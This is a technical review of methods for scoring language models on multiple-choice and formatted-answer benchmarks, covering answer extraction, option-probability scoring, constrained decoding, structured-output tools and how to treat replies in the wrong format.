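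However, answer matching can't recover a multiple-choice score from untidy replies. Scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points without the options, because writing an answer is harder than choosing one, and some models changed places in the ranking. More than half the questions were unsuitable because they needed the options to make sense or had several right answers, and the rest leaned toward science and mathematics.

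The reference answer can also be too narrow. While developing *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of knowledge about early reading, the researchers noticed that many models gave a valid synonym missing from the list of accepted answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several judges doesn't fix such omissions, because all the judges rely on the same incomplete reference. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague answer or a list of several answers.

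Cost is a weaker objection to the second call, because across 17 models answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with a large matcher. Models wrote longer replies when they had options, often solving the problem first and then going through the options one by one, and the extra text cost more than the second call.

### Keeping the extractor honest

The extraction prompt should present the reply as quoted text, since ChatGPT was more likely to answer the question itself when the reply looked like part of its own chat. The prompt should also allow "none" and forbid solving, as the one in *QVAC Genesis III* does with "DO NOT solve the question yourself". By contrast, *LEMON* (2026), a test of video understanding, uses GPT-4o to "infer the most probable choice" when its rules find no option, which encourages guessing.

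A short output limit may also help keep the extractor from solving the question itself. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) limited its extractor to four tokens, enough for a letter but not for a written solution. Such a limit leaves no room for the extractor to justify its choice, which would give a human checker something to inspect. Neither safeguard stops a capable model from recognizing the right answer immediately.

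If the extractor only has to find a letter, its input should not include the answer key. A program can compare the letter with the key afterwards. xVerify and answer matching can't work this way because they need the reference answer to judge a response. Leaving out the question too would make it even harder for the extractor to solve the question itself, but it would still need the options to turn "Mercury" into B, and some questions can be answered from the options alone.

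Many replies don't need a second model. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* tries six regular expressions on multiple-choice replies before it calls a fallback model. It records which method produced each verdict, so readers can separate answers in a recognized format from those the fallback model recovered. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) went back to using only rules for its multiple-choice exam after human checks showed that a model judge was accepting too many wrong answers. The rules failed to find an option in only 1.5% of 345,600 replies.

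None of these precautions shows how often the extractor is wrong on a particular exam. To measure that, people have to read a sample of replies without seeing the answer key. *LogicSkills* (2026), a test of formal logic, reports that its model extractor was 98 to 99% accurate on a sample of 100 replies. In one clear error, the extractor missed that a reply had changed its answer partway through. But GPT-4o did the first check, and a person read only the five replies it flagged and ten others. If GPT-4o overlooked the same kinds of error as the extractor, the 85 replies that nobody read could contain more errors.

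The sample must also be large enough. If people read 100 random replies and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 300 replies and no errors, that limit falls to about 1%. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared both regular expressions and a model judge with a human marker on a larger sample, which had 100 replies from each of three models on each of four exams.

The audit sample should include replies that were marked right. Checking only wrong and unparsed replies can uncover correct answers that the extractor missed, but not cases where it returned the right letter for a reply that never gave that answer. It also helps to run a regular expression alongside the second model and read the replies on which they disagree, particularly those where the expression finds nothing and the second model returns the right letter.

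## Scoring from option probabilities and forcing the output format

Researchers can get a model's answer without extracting it from a written reply. They can read the probabilities the model gives to the options before it writes anything, or they can use software that lets it write only an option. Both methods give an answer to every question, even when the model would otherwise have replied with something else.

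### First-token scoring

At each step, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. First-token scoring compares only the probabilities of the option letters at the start of the reply and takes the most likely letter as the answer. The table shows invented probabilities for the planet question, where the correct answer is B (Mercury).

| First token | Probability | Share among the letters |
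|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.90 | ignored |
| B | 0.04 | 50% |
| C | 0.02 | 25% |
| A | 0.01 | 12.5% |
| D | 0.01 | 12.5% |
| Anything else | 0.02 | ignored |

The scorer records B, the correct answer, and gives the model the point. But the model would most likely start its reply with "Sure", and the full reply might be "Sure! Mars is small and fast, so the answer is C", which is wrong.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on GSM8K. Forcing the model to start with other likely tokens hardly changed its accuracy.

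### Scoring the text of each option

A researcher can instead score the whole text of each option. The program adds "Mercury" to the question, finds the probability of each of its tokens, and does the same for the other options. The score of an option with n tokens is

log P(option | question) = Σ log P(tokenⱼ | question, earlier tokens), for j = 1 to n

and the option with the highest score counts as the answer.

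In the usual version, the model's input doesn't include the other options, so their order can't affect the result, as *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) points out. But the model also can't compare the options, and one such as "none of the above" makes no sense by itself.

Long options are at a disadvantage because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Suppose option C is "Mars", one token with a probability of 0.10, and option B is "Mercury, the innermost planet", five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The log scores are −2.30 for C and −3.47 for B, so C wins. Length normalization divides each score by the option's number of tokens, which raises B to −0.69 and leaves C at −2.30, so B wins.

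*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) divides by the number of characters instead, on four benchmarks whose options vary widely in length. Normalization can also overcorrect and favor long options, since the last words of a long phrase are often easy to predict. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) uses the sum, the mean, and a third version that adjusts for how likely the option is without the question, which reduces the advantage of common words.

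Both kinds of probability scoring have advantages. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) defends ranking options by probability because it needs no answer extraction and gives a repeatable score. However, the top-ranked option can still differ from the answer the model would have written.

### The 2024 comparisons with written replies

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often first-token scoring and the written reply gave different answers. They tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues, with the survey options in ten different orders. To read the survey replies, they trained a classifier that was 99% accurate on their test replies, compared with 55% for simple text matching.

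On the survey questions, the two methods disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Part of the disagreement came from refusals, since Llama 2 7B declined to answer about half of the questions and first-token scoring always records an option.

One prompt included a sample question that ended with "Answer: C". With this prompt, first-token scoring gave C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32% when the prompt instructed the model to start with a single letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly, so the sample changed the first-token probabilities much more than the replies.

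For MMLU, the researchers instructed the models to "only give a single letter". *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used the same instruction and added Gemma 7B. The table combines the results.

| Model | Answers that differed | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% or 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
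| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The two papers give different written-reply scores for Llama 2 7B. Comparing accuracy alone can also miss most of the disagreement between answers. Mixtral's two scores differ by only 0.4 points, although its answers differed on 9% of the questions.

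Some of the mismatch between the probability-based and written answers arises because Llama 2 started its replies with a space token and Gemma usually started with "Answer:", so the letter came second or third. *Look at the Text* reports that reading the later token made the probability-based answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written ones.

The second study also tested whether changing the order of the options changed the answer. It measured this with entropy,

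H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

where P(a) is the share of runs that gave answer a. H is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if the runs split evenly between two answers. Llama 2 7B's entropy was 1.04 with first-token scoring and 0.68 with written replies, and Gemma 7B's was 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral 7B v0.2, which usually began with the letter, it was 0.52 either way.

PriDe tries to correct first-token probabilities for a model's preference for particular letters. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, written replies still showed less letter bias than the corrected probabilities.

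Consistent answers are not always better, however. A model that refuses a survey question in every run has an entropy of zero, and refusals probably explain some of the stability of Llama 2's written survey answers. All these models are several generations old, so their mismatch rates are of historical interest.

### Later tests of first-token scoring

Newer models' scores can still vary widely with the scoring method. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested a model recorded as Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. It scored 77.2% when it wrote a reply and 75.8% when the scorer read the letter probabilities after a plain prompt with five examples. When the scorer read the first token of a chat reply, the score was 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Verma attributes the low score to looking for the letter in the wrong position. The gap between the written-reply and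 first-token chat scores was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B.

Scoring from option probabilities can give a higher or lower score than scoring written answers. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma 4 scored 86.6% from probabilities and 45.7% from written answers on a cybersecurity exam, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% from probabilities and 85.9% from written answers. These figures alone don't show which method better measured what either model knew, since a written score can be low because of poor answer extraction.

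A direct check is whether the most likely first token is an option letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) checked this before and after adding "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" to the start of the reply. The model continues from those words as if it had written them. The table shows results on MMLU.

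| Model | Most likely token is a letter: no start | With start | First-token accuracy: no start | With start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |

Phi-4 would have started its answer with a letter on only about one question in nine, but choosing its most probable option letter gave the right answer 76% of the time. First-token scoring can therefore detect knowledge even when the model is unlikely to start with a letter. It can also miss much of what a model knows, as with Gemma 2 9B, which scored 33.9% without the pre-written start and 72.1% with it.

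Adding an answer-only instruction to the prompt raised Gemma 2 9B's score to 70.2% but lowered Mistral Nemo's from 65.1% to 58.1%.

Even when the first token is a valid option letter, it may not be the model's answer. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", in which the scorer counts the article "A" as option A.

### Checking how much probability the options have

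A low sum of the options' probabilities is a useful warning sign. In the invented example, the sum is only 0.08, but B appears to have a 50% probability once the scorer ignores "Sure".

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much more extreme cases in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. They quoted a multiple-choice question in the prompt, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave the token "A" a probability of almost 1 because it was about to answer the quoted question. The five numbers together had a probability of about 5 in a trillion, yet the scorer could still rescale their probabilities and return a forecast.

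Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance. When a question the reader got right was compared with one the reader got wrong, the forecast was higher for the first about 49% of the time, counting ties as half (chance is 50%). Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised this to 62%. On all nine models tested, the numbers typically had less than half the probability before this change and more than half after it.

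A score can still be useful when the options it compares have very low probabilities. In another test, the scorer estimated a model's confidence in its TriviaQA answers by comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". On the three Qwen3 models, these words together typically had a probability of no more than about 5 in 100 million, but comparing them ranked a right answer above a wrong one 86% of the time.

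Guo and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the options' probabilities, checking the most likely token, and reading what the model writes when nothing restricts it. The options also need different first tokens. If every option starts with the same space token, they all get the same first-token score, even if that score is high. Leaving out the prompt's final space can also cause a failure, because the model's next token may be the space itself.

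### Which APIs provide the probabilities

Scoring from option probabilities is mainly a tool for open models, because researchers can run these models themselves and read every probability. Companies that offer models through an API decide what to reveal. *MORABLES* (2025) got the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o from OpenAI's API, and these normally included the option letters, but it could not get probabilities for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models it tested. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports that the APIs it used for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not provide the needed probabilities either.

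One workaround is to ask repeatedly and count the answers. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses ten samples at a temperature of 1. Ten samples will often miss a rare answer. A token with a probability of 0.04 would not appear in about two-thirds of such sets, since 0.96¹⁰ is about 0.66.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding restricts what the model can write. At each step, software sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If p(t) is the original probability of an allowed token t, its new probability is

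p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all allowed tokens u

Suppose the software allows only A, B, C or D as the first token of the reply to the planet question, so the reply can no longer start with "Sure". The four letters' original probabilities sum to 0.08, so B's new probability is 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.5 and C's is 0.25.

The sum is the same for every allowed token, so for any two allowed tokens s and t,

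p′(s) / p′(t) = p(s) / p(t)

Rescaling therefore can't change which letter is most likely. If the software picks the most likely letter and then ends the reply, it gives the same answer as first-token scoring with the same prompt and the same four tokens. If it instead samples a letter from the rescaled probabilities, it will sometimes give a different answer.

A reply of "B" produced by constrained decoding looks like compliance with an answer-only instruction. The extractor would parse every reply, so c in the scoring formula would be 1. But the reply may still misrepresent the model, which would have written "Sure" and argued for C without the constraint. Constrained decoding removes the unparsed or wordy replies that would reveal this problem, without changing the probabilities that caused it.

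### What the tools guarantee

Providers offer several tools for controlling the form of a reply, and a researcher can also use a token limit.

| Tool | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| JSON schema | A completed reply has the specified fields and types | Wrong content, a refusal or a cut-off reply |
| Strict function call | The function's name and inputs fit the schema | The wrong function or inputs, or an unnecessary call |
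| Pre-written start | The reply starts with the given words | Anything after those words |
| Token limit | The output is no longer than the limit | The model may not reach an answer |

A JSON schema describes the fields that a reply must contain. For an exam, it could require an "answer" field whose only allowed values are A, B, C and D. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* says that constrained decoding guarantees valid JSON with the required fields. The supported models include Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's API has a similar setting, according to *Anthropic 结构化输出官方文档*, Seven Mental's notes on Anthropic's documentation. Google's Gemini API also had one when Castillo tested it in 2024.

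The guarantee covers only completed replies, so Vercel's *Anthropic Messages Structured Outputs with AI Gateway* tells developers to check for refusals, errors and token limits before parsing. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* notes that schemas for Claude can't restrict the size of a number or the length of a string. A schema could therefore require a numerical answer but not limit it to between 0 and 100.

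A schema also can't make the content right. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that take customers' orders. A schema can ensure that a quantity is a whole number, but not that it is the quantity the customer wanted. The model gpt-oss-120b handled 83.0% of orders correctly with only a prompt and 81.3% with an enforced schema, which is no clear difference.

Enforcing a format can also lower accuracy. In Verma's tests of three models, enforcing JSON instead of only asking for it lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 points. The upper end of that range is much larger than the average loss Lee and colleagues found.

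A model could also submit its exam answer through a function call, and Anthropic's strict mode guarantees that the function name and inputs fit the schema. Verma compared strict and ordinary calls on a public benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, strict calls raised the share in a valid format from 84.5% to 100%, but the share that were correct only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Neither figure changed for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose calls were already valid. Mistral also called a function in 54% of the cases where it shouldn't have called any.

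A pre-written start to the response can prevent an opening such as "Sure". Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* used to recommend this for skipping introductions and enforcing formats, although it didn't work with extended thinking. Newer Claude models no longer support it. A user's June 2026 post on a Google forum, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, includes an API error stating that the model "does not support assistant message prefill". Researchers can still use pre-written starts with open models, and lm-evaluation-harness has a setting for them.

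Pre-writing the start of the reply doesn't work for every model. Even with this start, Phi-4's most likely token was an option letter on only 41% of MMLU questions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked models to choose a number, and Mistral 7B gave valid replies a total probability of less than 1 in 10,000 with a pre-written start.

A token limit is the crudest way to force a short answer. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with limits from 8 to 1,024 tokens. It scored 0.08% at 8 tokens, when every reply was cut off, 51.6% at 256 and 93.2% at 1,024. In a separate test, raising the limit to 4,096 did not improve the score. With reasoning turned on and a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored only 8.4% because it typically reached the limit while still reasoning.

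A short token limit can distort a comparison between model versions. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 reasons by default, while Opus 4.8 did not, and the token limit covers the reasoning too. A limit that worked with the older model could therefore leave the newer one without an answer. A program that always reads the first part of the response could also fail, because the reasoning now comes before the text.

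Prompting a model to reason less is not a reliable substitute for enforcing a limit. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B to reason in 256 tokens, it used 433 on average.

### Why the order of the fields matters

A schema can require reasoning as well as an answer. These two replies contain the same fields:

- `{"reasoning": "Mercury is closest to the Sun.", "answer": "B"}`
- `{"answer": "B", "reasoning": "Mercury is closest to the Sun."}`

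When a model writes its reasoning before choosing an answer, its choice depends on P(answer | question, reasoning). When it answers without reasoning first, as GPT-3.5 did in its JSON-mode replies to the Last Letter task, the choice depends only on P(answer | question).

When the answer comes first, the software forces the model to write `{"answer": "` and then allows only the four option letters. Picking the most likely letter is the same as first-token scoring with `{"answer": "` as a pre-written start.

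The MMLU schema in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by putting a "thought" field before an "answer" field that accepts only A, B, C or D. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) uses "reasoning" and then "answer" for GSM8K. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) changed only the wording of the field names and found that accuracy could rise or fall, depending on the model and task.

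The order should matter less for a model with hidden reasoning. Seven Mental notes that Anthropic's software restricts Claude's reply but not its thinking.

Other models can do something similar by reasoning in ordinary text and then answering under constraints. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) tested this on Last Letter with six Qwen models. With the same free reasoning, constraining the final JSON raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points, including a rise from 89.6% to 91.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. These gains are small, but they show that constraints need not lower accuracy if they apply only after the reasoning.

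### How blocking distorts whole replies

Blocking tokens one step at a time can also make some valid replies far too likely. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five digits, each 0 or 1. The model assigns equal probability to all 32 possible strings. The format allows all 16 strings that start with 1, but the only string it allows that starts with 0 is 00000, so 17 strings are valid.

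Both digits are allowed at the first step, so the model starts with 0 half the time. The software then allows only zeros for the remaining four digits, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2, while each of the other 16 valid strings has 1/2 × 1/16, or about 3%. If the software only removed the invalid strings and kept the relative probabilities of the rest, each valid string would have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

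In general, if Zᵢ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step i, the probability of a whole reply x changes from p(x) to

q(x) = p(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

The more probability the software has to block while generating a reply, the more forcing the output format raises that reply's probability. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that this method commits to the start of a reply even if the most likely continuations are invalid.

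The same thing can happen with a single letter. Suppose a model starts its reply with "A" with probability 0.05, but usually as an article, so it stops after the letter in only 2% of those replies. It starts with "B" with probability 0.04 and stops there in 90% of those replies. The probabilities of "C" and "D" are negligible.

| Letter | Probability as first token | Probability of stopping there | Probability of a bare letter |
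|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.036 |

Constrained decoding and first-token scoring both choose A. But among the replies that consist only of a letter, B accounts for 97%.

When the list of options is short, a scorer can easily account for replies that continue past an option by multiplying each option's probability by the probability that the reply then ends. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* does this for numbers, because a reply that starts with "1" might continue as "14".

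Longer formats have too many possible replies to list. A simple alternative is to let the model write freely and discard replies until one fits the format. This gives the right distribution but can be slow. In the "Sure" example, at most 8% of replies could be a bare letter, so getting one would take at least 12.5 attempts on average.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes two faster methods. Grammar-aligned decoding approaches the right distribution over time, and a method based on Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with a valid reply and repeatedly revises it. *The Parser Already Knows* proposes a correction called SHIM, which needs less computation and estimates how many valid continuations each token leaves open. In the example with digits, SHIM moves the first-step probabilities from an even split toward the correct values of 1/17 for 0 and 16/17 for 1.

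Constraints can also force a model to split text into unusual tokens. For example, a model might normally write a quotation mark and the next letter as one token, while the software requires two. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this can significantly reduce accuracy and proposed DOMINO, a method that enforces the format while interfering as little as possible with the model's usual tokens.

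None of these corrections would recover C in the "Sure" example. They restore the model's relative probabilities for replies that fit the format, and the reply containing the argument for C doesn't fit it.

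## Whether a formatting failure should count as a wrong answer

Forcing a format prevents formatting failures, but it can hide what a model would have written. Researchers who let models write freely have to decide how to score replies in the wrong format, and that decision can affect scores more than the model's knowledge does. *Probing Memes in LLMs* scored every reply in two rounds, first counting any reply that broke the requested format as wrong, then also accepting answers in many other forms.

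One of the exams was MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The prompt asked for "Answer:" and a boxed result without any explanation, and the reasoning model MiniMax-M1 broke that format 497 times. It therefore can't have scored more than 0.6% in the first round, but it scored 97.2% in the second. The low score is not a useful measure of the model's mathematical ability, but software that needed the exact format could have used almost none of its answers.

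### The argument for strict scoring

The argument for giving no credit has three premises:

1. The prompt announced the required form, so producing it was part of the task.
2. Examiners hold people to the same rule.
3. Software that uses a model needs output it can read, so a right answer in the wrong form is useless to it.

If these are true, a reply in the wrong form has failed the task, whatever the model knew.

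Researchers often specify the answer format less clearly than they think. Chen and colleagues' prompt never asked for lower case, yet they counted "[Yes]" as a failure. In the Japanese medical exam study, the researchers didn't tell a model to choose one option until it had given an unusable reply. Strict scoring is hard to defend in such cases.

Examiners also hold people to strict formatting rules. The Japanese Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2014) stated in the booklet for that year's medical exam that two or more marks count as wrong on a question with one answer, and that one mark or three count as wrong on a question that asks for two. Yamagata Prefecture's *令和6年度 准看護師試験問題*, an exam paper for assistant nurses, warns that answers in ballpoint pen will get no score and that traces of an erased answer may cause a marking error. Similarly, a model's reply may go unparsed or be misread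 when it is scored.

But the nursing paper also shows candidates good and bad examples of a filled-in mark, and nearly everyone can learn to fill in an answer sheet, so the rule probably changes few results. Models differ far more in how well they follow a format. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, regular expressions failed on 0.4% of the MMLU replies from the 22-billion-parameter EuroLLM model and on 94.1% of those from the 1.7-billion-parameter version. With differences that large, a formatting rule can decide how models rank. Also, if a candidate fails for using the wrong pen, nobody takes the result as evidence about their nursing knowledge.

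The best reason for strict scoring is that software needs answers in a fixed format, but that is a reason to test the format the software will use. Qwen models that reliably wrote set phrases still chose the wrong JSON keys, which suggests that compliance with one format is a poor guide to compliance with another. Few people also ask a chat model for an option letter. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) estimate in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that only 7.2% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something.

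### The argument against it

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Researchers report the score as knowledge of a subject, such as medicine or law.
2. Compliance can change between versions of a model for reasons that have nothing to do with that knowledge.
3. The failure is often cheap to repair.

Strict scoring therefore makes an exam score a worse measure of what the exam is meant to test, and researchers could usually avoid this problem.

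*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of whether benchmarks measure what they claim to, supports this view. It found that 21.1% of benchmarks require specific output formats, which can themselves be difficult for models. It recommends testing that skill separately and allowing retries, so that researchers can trace a low score to the right cause. If a language model extracts the answers, researchers should also check it for errors and bias.

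Liu and colleagues say that accuracy on MHGraphBench's letter-only questions partly reflects how well a model controls its output, and they list this as both a limitation and a finding.

In their study, however, the problem could directly affect only the five GPT models, because a program had to parse their written replies. For the ten open models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the option letters, so there were no replies to parse. The GPT models still averaged 68% to 70% on the eight larger tasks, compared with 56% for the best open model. Unparsed replies can't explain that gap, since they could only have lowered the GPT scores.

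In 2023, a newer version of GPT-4 got a lower strict score on programming than the earlier version because it put code markers around its programs, even though its lenient score rose. Anyone who treated the strict score as a measure of programming ability would have wrongly concluded that the newer version was worse at programming.

### Repairing the extraction of Korean answers

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, which combines 54 benchmarks so that researchers can assemble exams by subject, skill and language. The prompts ask for the final answer in a box. If the answer can't be extracted, BenchHub counts the reply as wrong, because such failures partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the exam. With the same instruction, extraction failed on 97.99% of Gemma 3 4B's Korean replies but only 13.33% of its English ones.

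The researchers then improved their Korean extraction rules and rescored the saved replies. The table shows the models whose failure rates changed most.

| Model | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.99% | 1.14% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.77% | 14.81% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 12.64% | 9.28% |

For all three models, the earlier figure equals the share of replies without a box, so the first version of the scoring apparently accepted only boxed answers. Gemma did ignore the instruction in Korean, as BenchHub's argument requires. But it usually gave an answer, and scoring 98% of its replies as wrong would have shown almost nothing about its knowledge of subjects such as Korean law or medicine.

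It is uncertain how much the fallback rules reduced the failure rates. Another table in the paper lists 43.40% of Gemma's Korean replies and 46.90% of Olmo 3 7B's as unreadable even with those rules, which contradicts the figures above. That table may show results from an earlier version of the rules. Even if its figure for Gemma is right, the rules lowered Gemma's failure rate by more than 54 percentage points on the same replies.

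The researchers also read 160 of the remaining failures, ten from each model, and found a valid answer in only two. The rest contained irrelevant explanations, repeated options or no answer. This is the best evidence that using a good extractor, then marking any reply it can't parse as wrong, is a workable compromise that loses few right answers.

The rankings hardly changed. The rank correlation between the original and rescored results was 0.99 overall and at least 0.98 for each way of dividing the questions. This supports the paper's claim that extraction errors don't explain the differences between its Korean and English rankings. It is weaker evidence that the errors were harmless. The rank correlation is

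ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is a model's change in rank and n is the number of models. With the 15 models in the study, if one moves up two places and two others each drop one, Σ d² is 6 and ρ is still 0.99. A weak model can gain many points without overtaking more than a couple of others. Someone deciding whether to use Gemma 3 4B in Korean would care about the points.

Resending the prompt is another simple fix, but it doesn't always work. *ScopeBench* resent its prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and recovered none of the unparsed replies.

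### Five hard cases

The table shows five invented replies to the planet question, in which B is Mercury and C is Mars. Strict scoring gives no credit for any of them.

| Case | Reply |
|---|---|
| Right text, wrong letter | C. Mercury |
| Two letters | B or C |
| Refusal | I can't help with exam questions. |
| Cut-off reply | Venus needs 225 days, Mercury needs 88 and |
| Reasoning that contradicts the letter | Mercury is closest to the Sun, so its year is shortest. Answer: C |

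If the correct option is "B. Mercury", a reply of "C. Mercury" suggests that the model knew the planet but matched it to the wrong letter. On an exam meant to test astronomy, that reply arguably deserves credit. The scorer would then also have to reject "B. Mars", because accepting whichever part is correct would give a model two chances at each question. A simpler policy is to treat both replies as having no clear answer, as the human readers in Molfese and colleagues' study did.

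Giving full credit to replies that name several options would reward hedging, and a model that named every option would score 100%. A scorer could instead give 1/k of a point when a reply names k options and one of them is right. Naming all five options would earn 0.2 points, the same as the average score from guessing. In the Japanese study, GPT-4 named two options on eight questions, three on four and four on three. If the right option was always among them, this rule would have added 8/2 + 4/3 + 3/4, or about 6 points out of 292. The ministry's rule gives no credit for such replies, which is simpler, and fair if the prompt says to choose one option.

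*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese licensing exams for several health professions, marks refusals wrong. Otherwise a model could raise its accuracy by declining the hard questions. Marking refusals wrong seems right for an accuracy score, but a model may refuse because of its safety training even if it could answer correctly. *JMed48k* examines this possibility in a separate test that forces the model to guess, and leaves the main score unchanged.

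Cut-off replies are harder to judge because the researcher chose the limit and often didn't mention it in the prompt. *Probing Memes in LLMs* marked them wrong in both rounds. With hidden reasoning on, GLM-4.5-Air reached the limit of 28,672 tokens on 506 of 5,399 MMLU-Redux questions and scored 83.5%. With hidden reasoning off and a request to reason step by step, it reached its limit on 15 questions and scored 88.1%.

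Hidden reasoning therefore appears to have made the model worse, but the two scores would have been equal if a higher limit had let it answer about half of the 506 questions correctly. Marking cut-off replies wrong makes sense if the study is about what a model can do within a fixed limit. If the study is about knowledge, the researchers should rerun those questions with a higher limit.

Balepur and colleagues give an example in which a model's reasoning contradicts its final letter. Asked what heat, light and sound are forms of, the model chooses "fuel", then explains that all three are forms of energy. They propose grading explanations as well as answers. This could give partial credit for a well-explained wrong answer on subjective questions, and would reveal a gap in the model's knowledge when it explains a right answer poorly.

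Reading the reasoning only when the letter is wrong can raise a score but never lower it. The final letter should therefore stand unless researchers also grade the reasoning behind right answers. The reply in the table has a readable final answer, so its fault is an inconsistency, not a formatting failure.

### How recent benchmarks decide

Recent benchmarks treat unparsed replies differently, partly because they have different purposes. *JMed48k* marks them wrong, along with missing results, so that every model is scored on the same number of questions. This is convenient, but a model then loses points if the researchers' software fails to get or save its reply.

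*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which had models sort documents into 16 categories, also counts unparsed replies as errors, and acknowledges that this mixes accuracy with instruction following. Of 38,377 documents, 9 had unparsed replies from gpt-oss-20b and 2,771 had unparsed replies from Mistral 7B. The study compared three prompts within each model, then repeated the comparisons without the affected documents. Mistral's accuracy rose by about three points, but no comparison changed direction. Because each comparison used a single model, the results don't show that a ranking of different models would be equally stable.

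*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), which tests how consistently models assess the risk of bias in medical studies, excludes malformed replies. After retries, 626 trials remained for GPT-5.1 but only 554 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models are therefore scored on somewhat different sets of trials, and a model whose replies tend to be malformed on hard cases is scored on an easier set.

*ScopeBench* labels unparsed replies "unknown" and keeps them in the total, but doesn't count them as errors of any type. That keeps the exam the same for every model. It also lowers the measured error rates of a model that often gives replies that can't be parsed, so readers need to see the number of unknowns next to the error rates.

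*QuickScope* (2026) counts unparsed replies as correct. Its purpose is to find the questions that a model gets wrong most often, and counting unparsed replies as errors would steer the search toward questions that merely cause parsing problems. These problems were fairly common for gpt-5-mini, affecting 9% of its replies on one benchmark. Counting unparsed replies as correct would make no sense in a ranking of models, because it would reward formatting failures.

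Some researchers calculate both strict and lenient scores but disagree about which to report as the result. *Probing Memes in LLMs* reports the lenient score. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports the strict score and uses the lenient one only to explain failures. In its tests on science questions and easier mathematics problems, Phi-4-Reasoning often failed to produce an answer that the scorer could use. The strict score matters to someone who wants to put that model into the same software, but it does not measure the model's mathematical ability.

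### Recording the form and the answer separately

Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, propose keeping two layers of results. The first records what happened before anyone marked the answer: whether the reply ended by itself or reached the token limit, how long it was, whether it gave a final answer, and whether the program could parse that answer. The second records whether the answer was right, wrong or ambiguous, and how the researchers decided.

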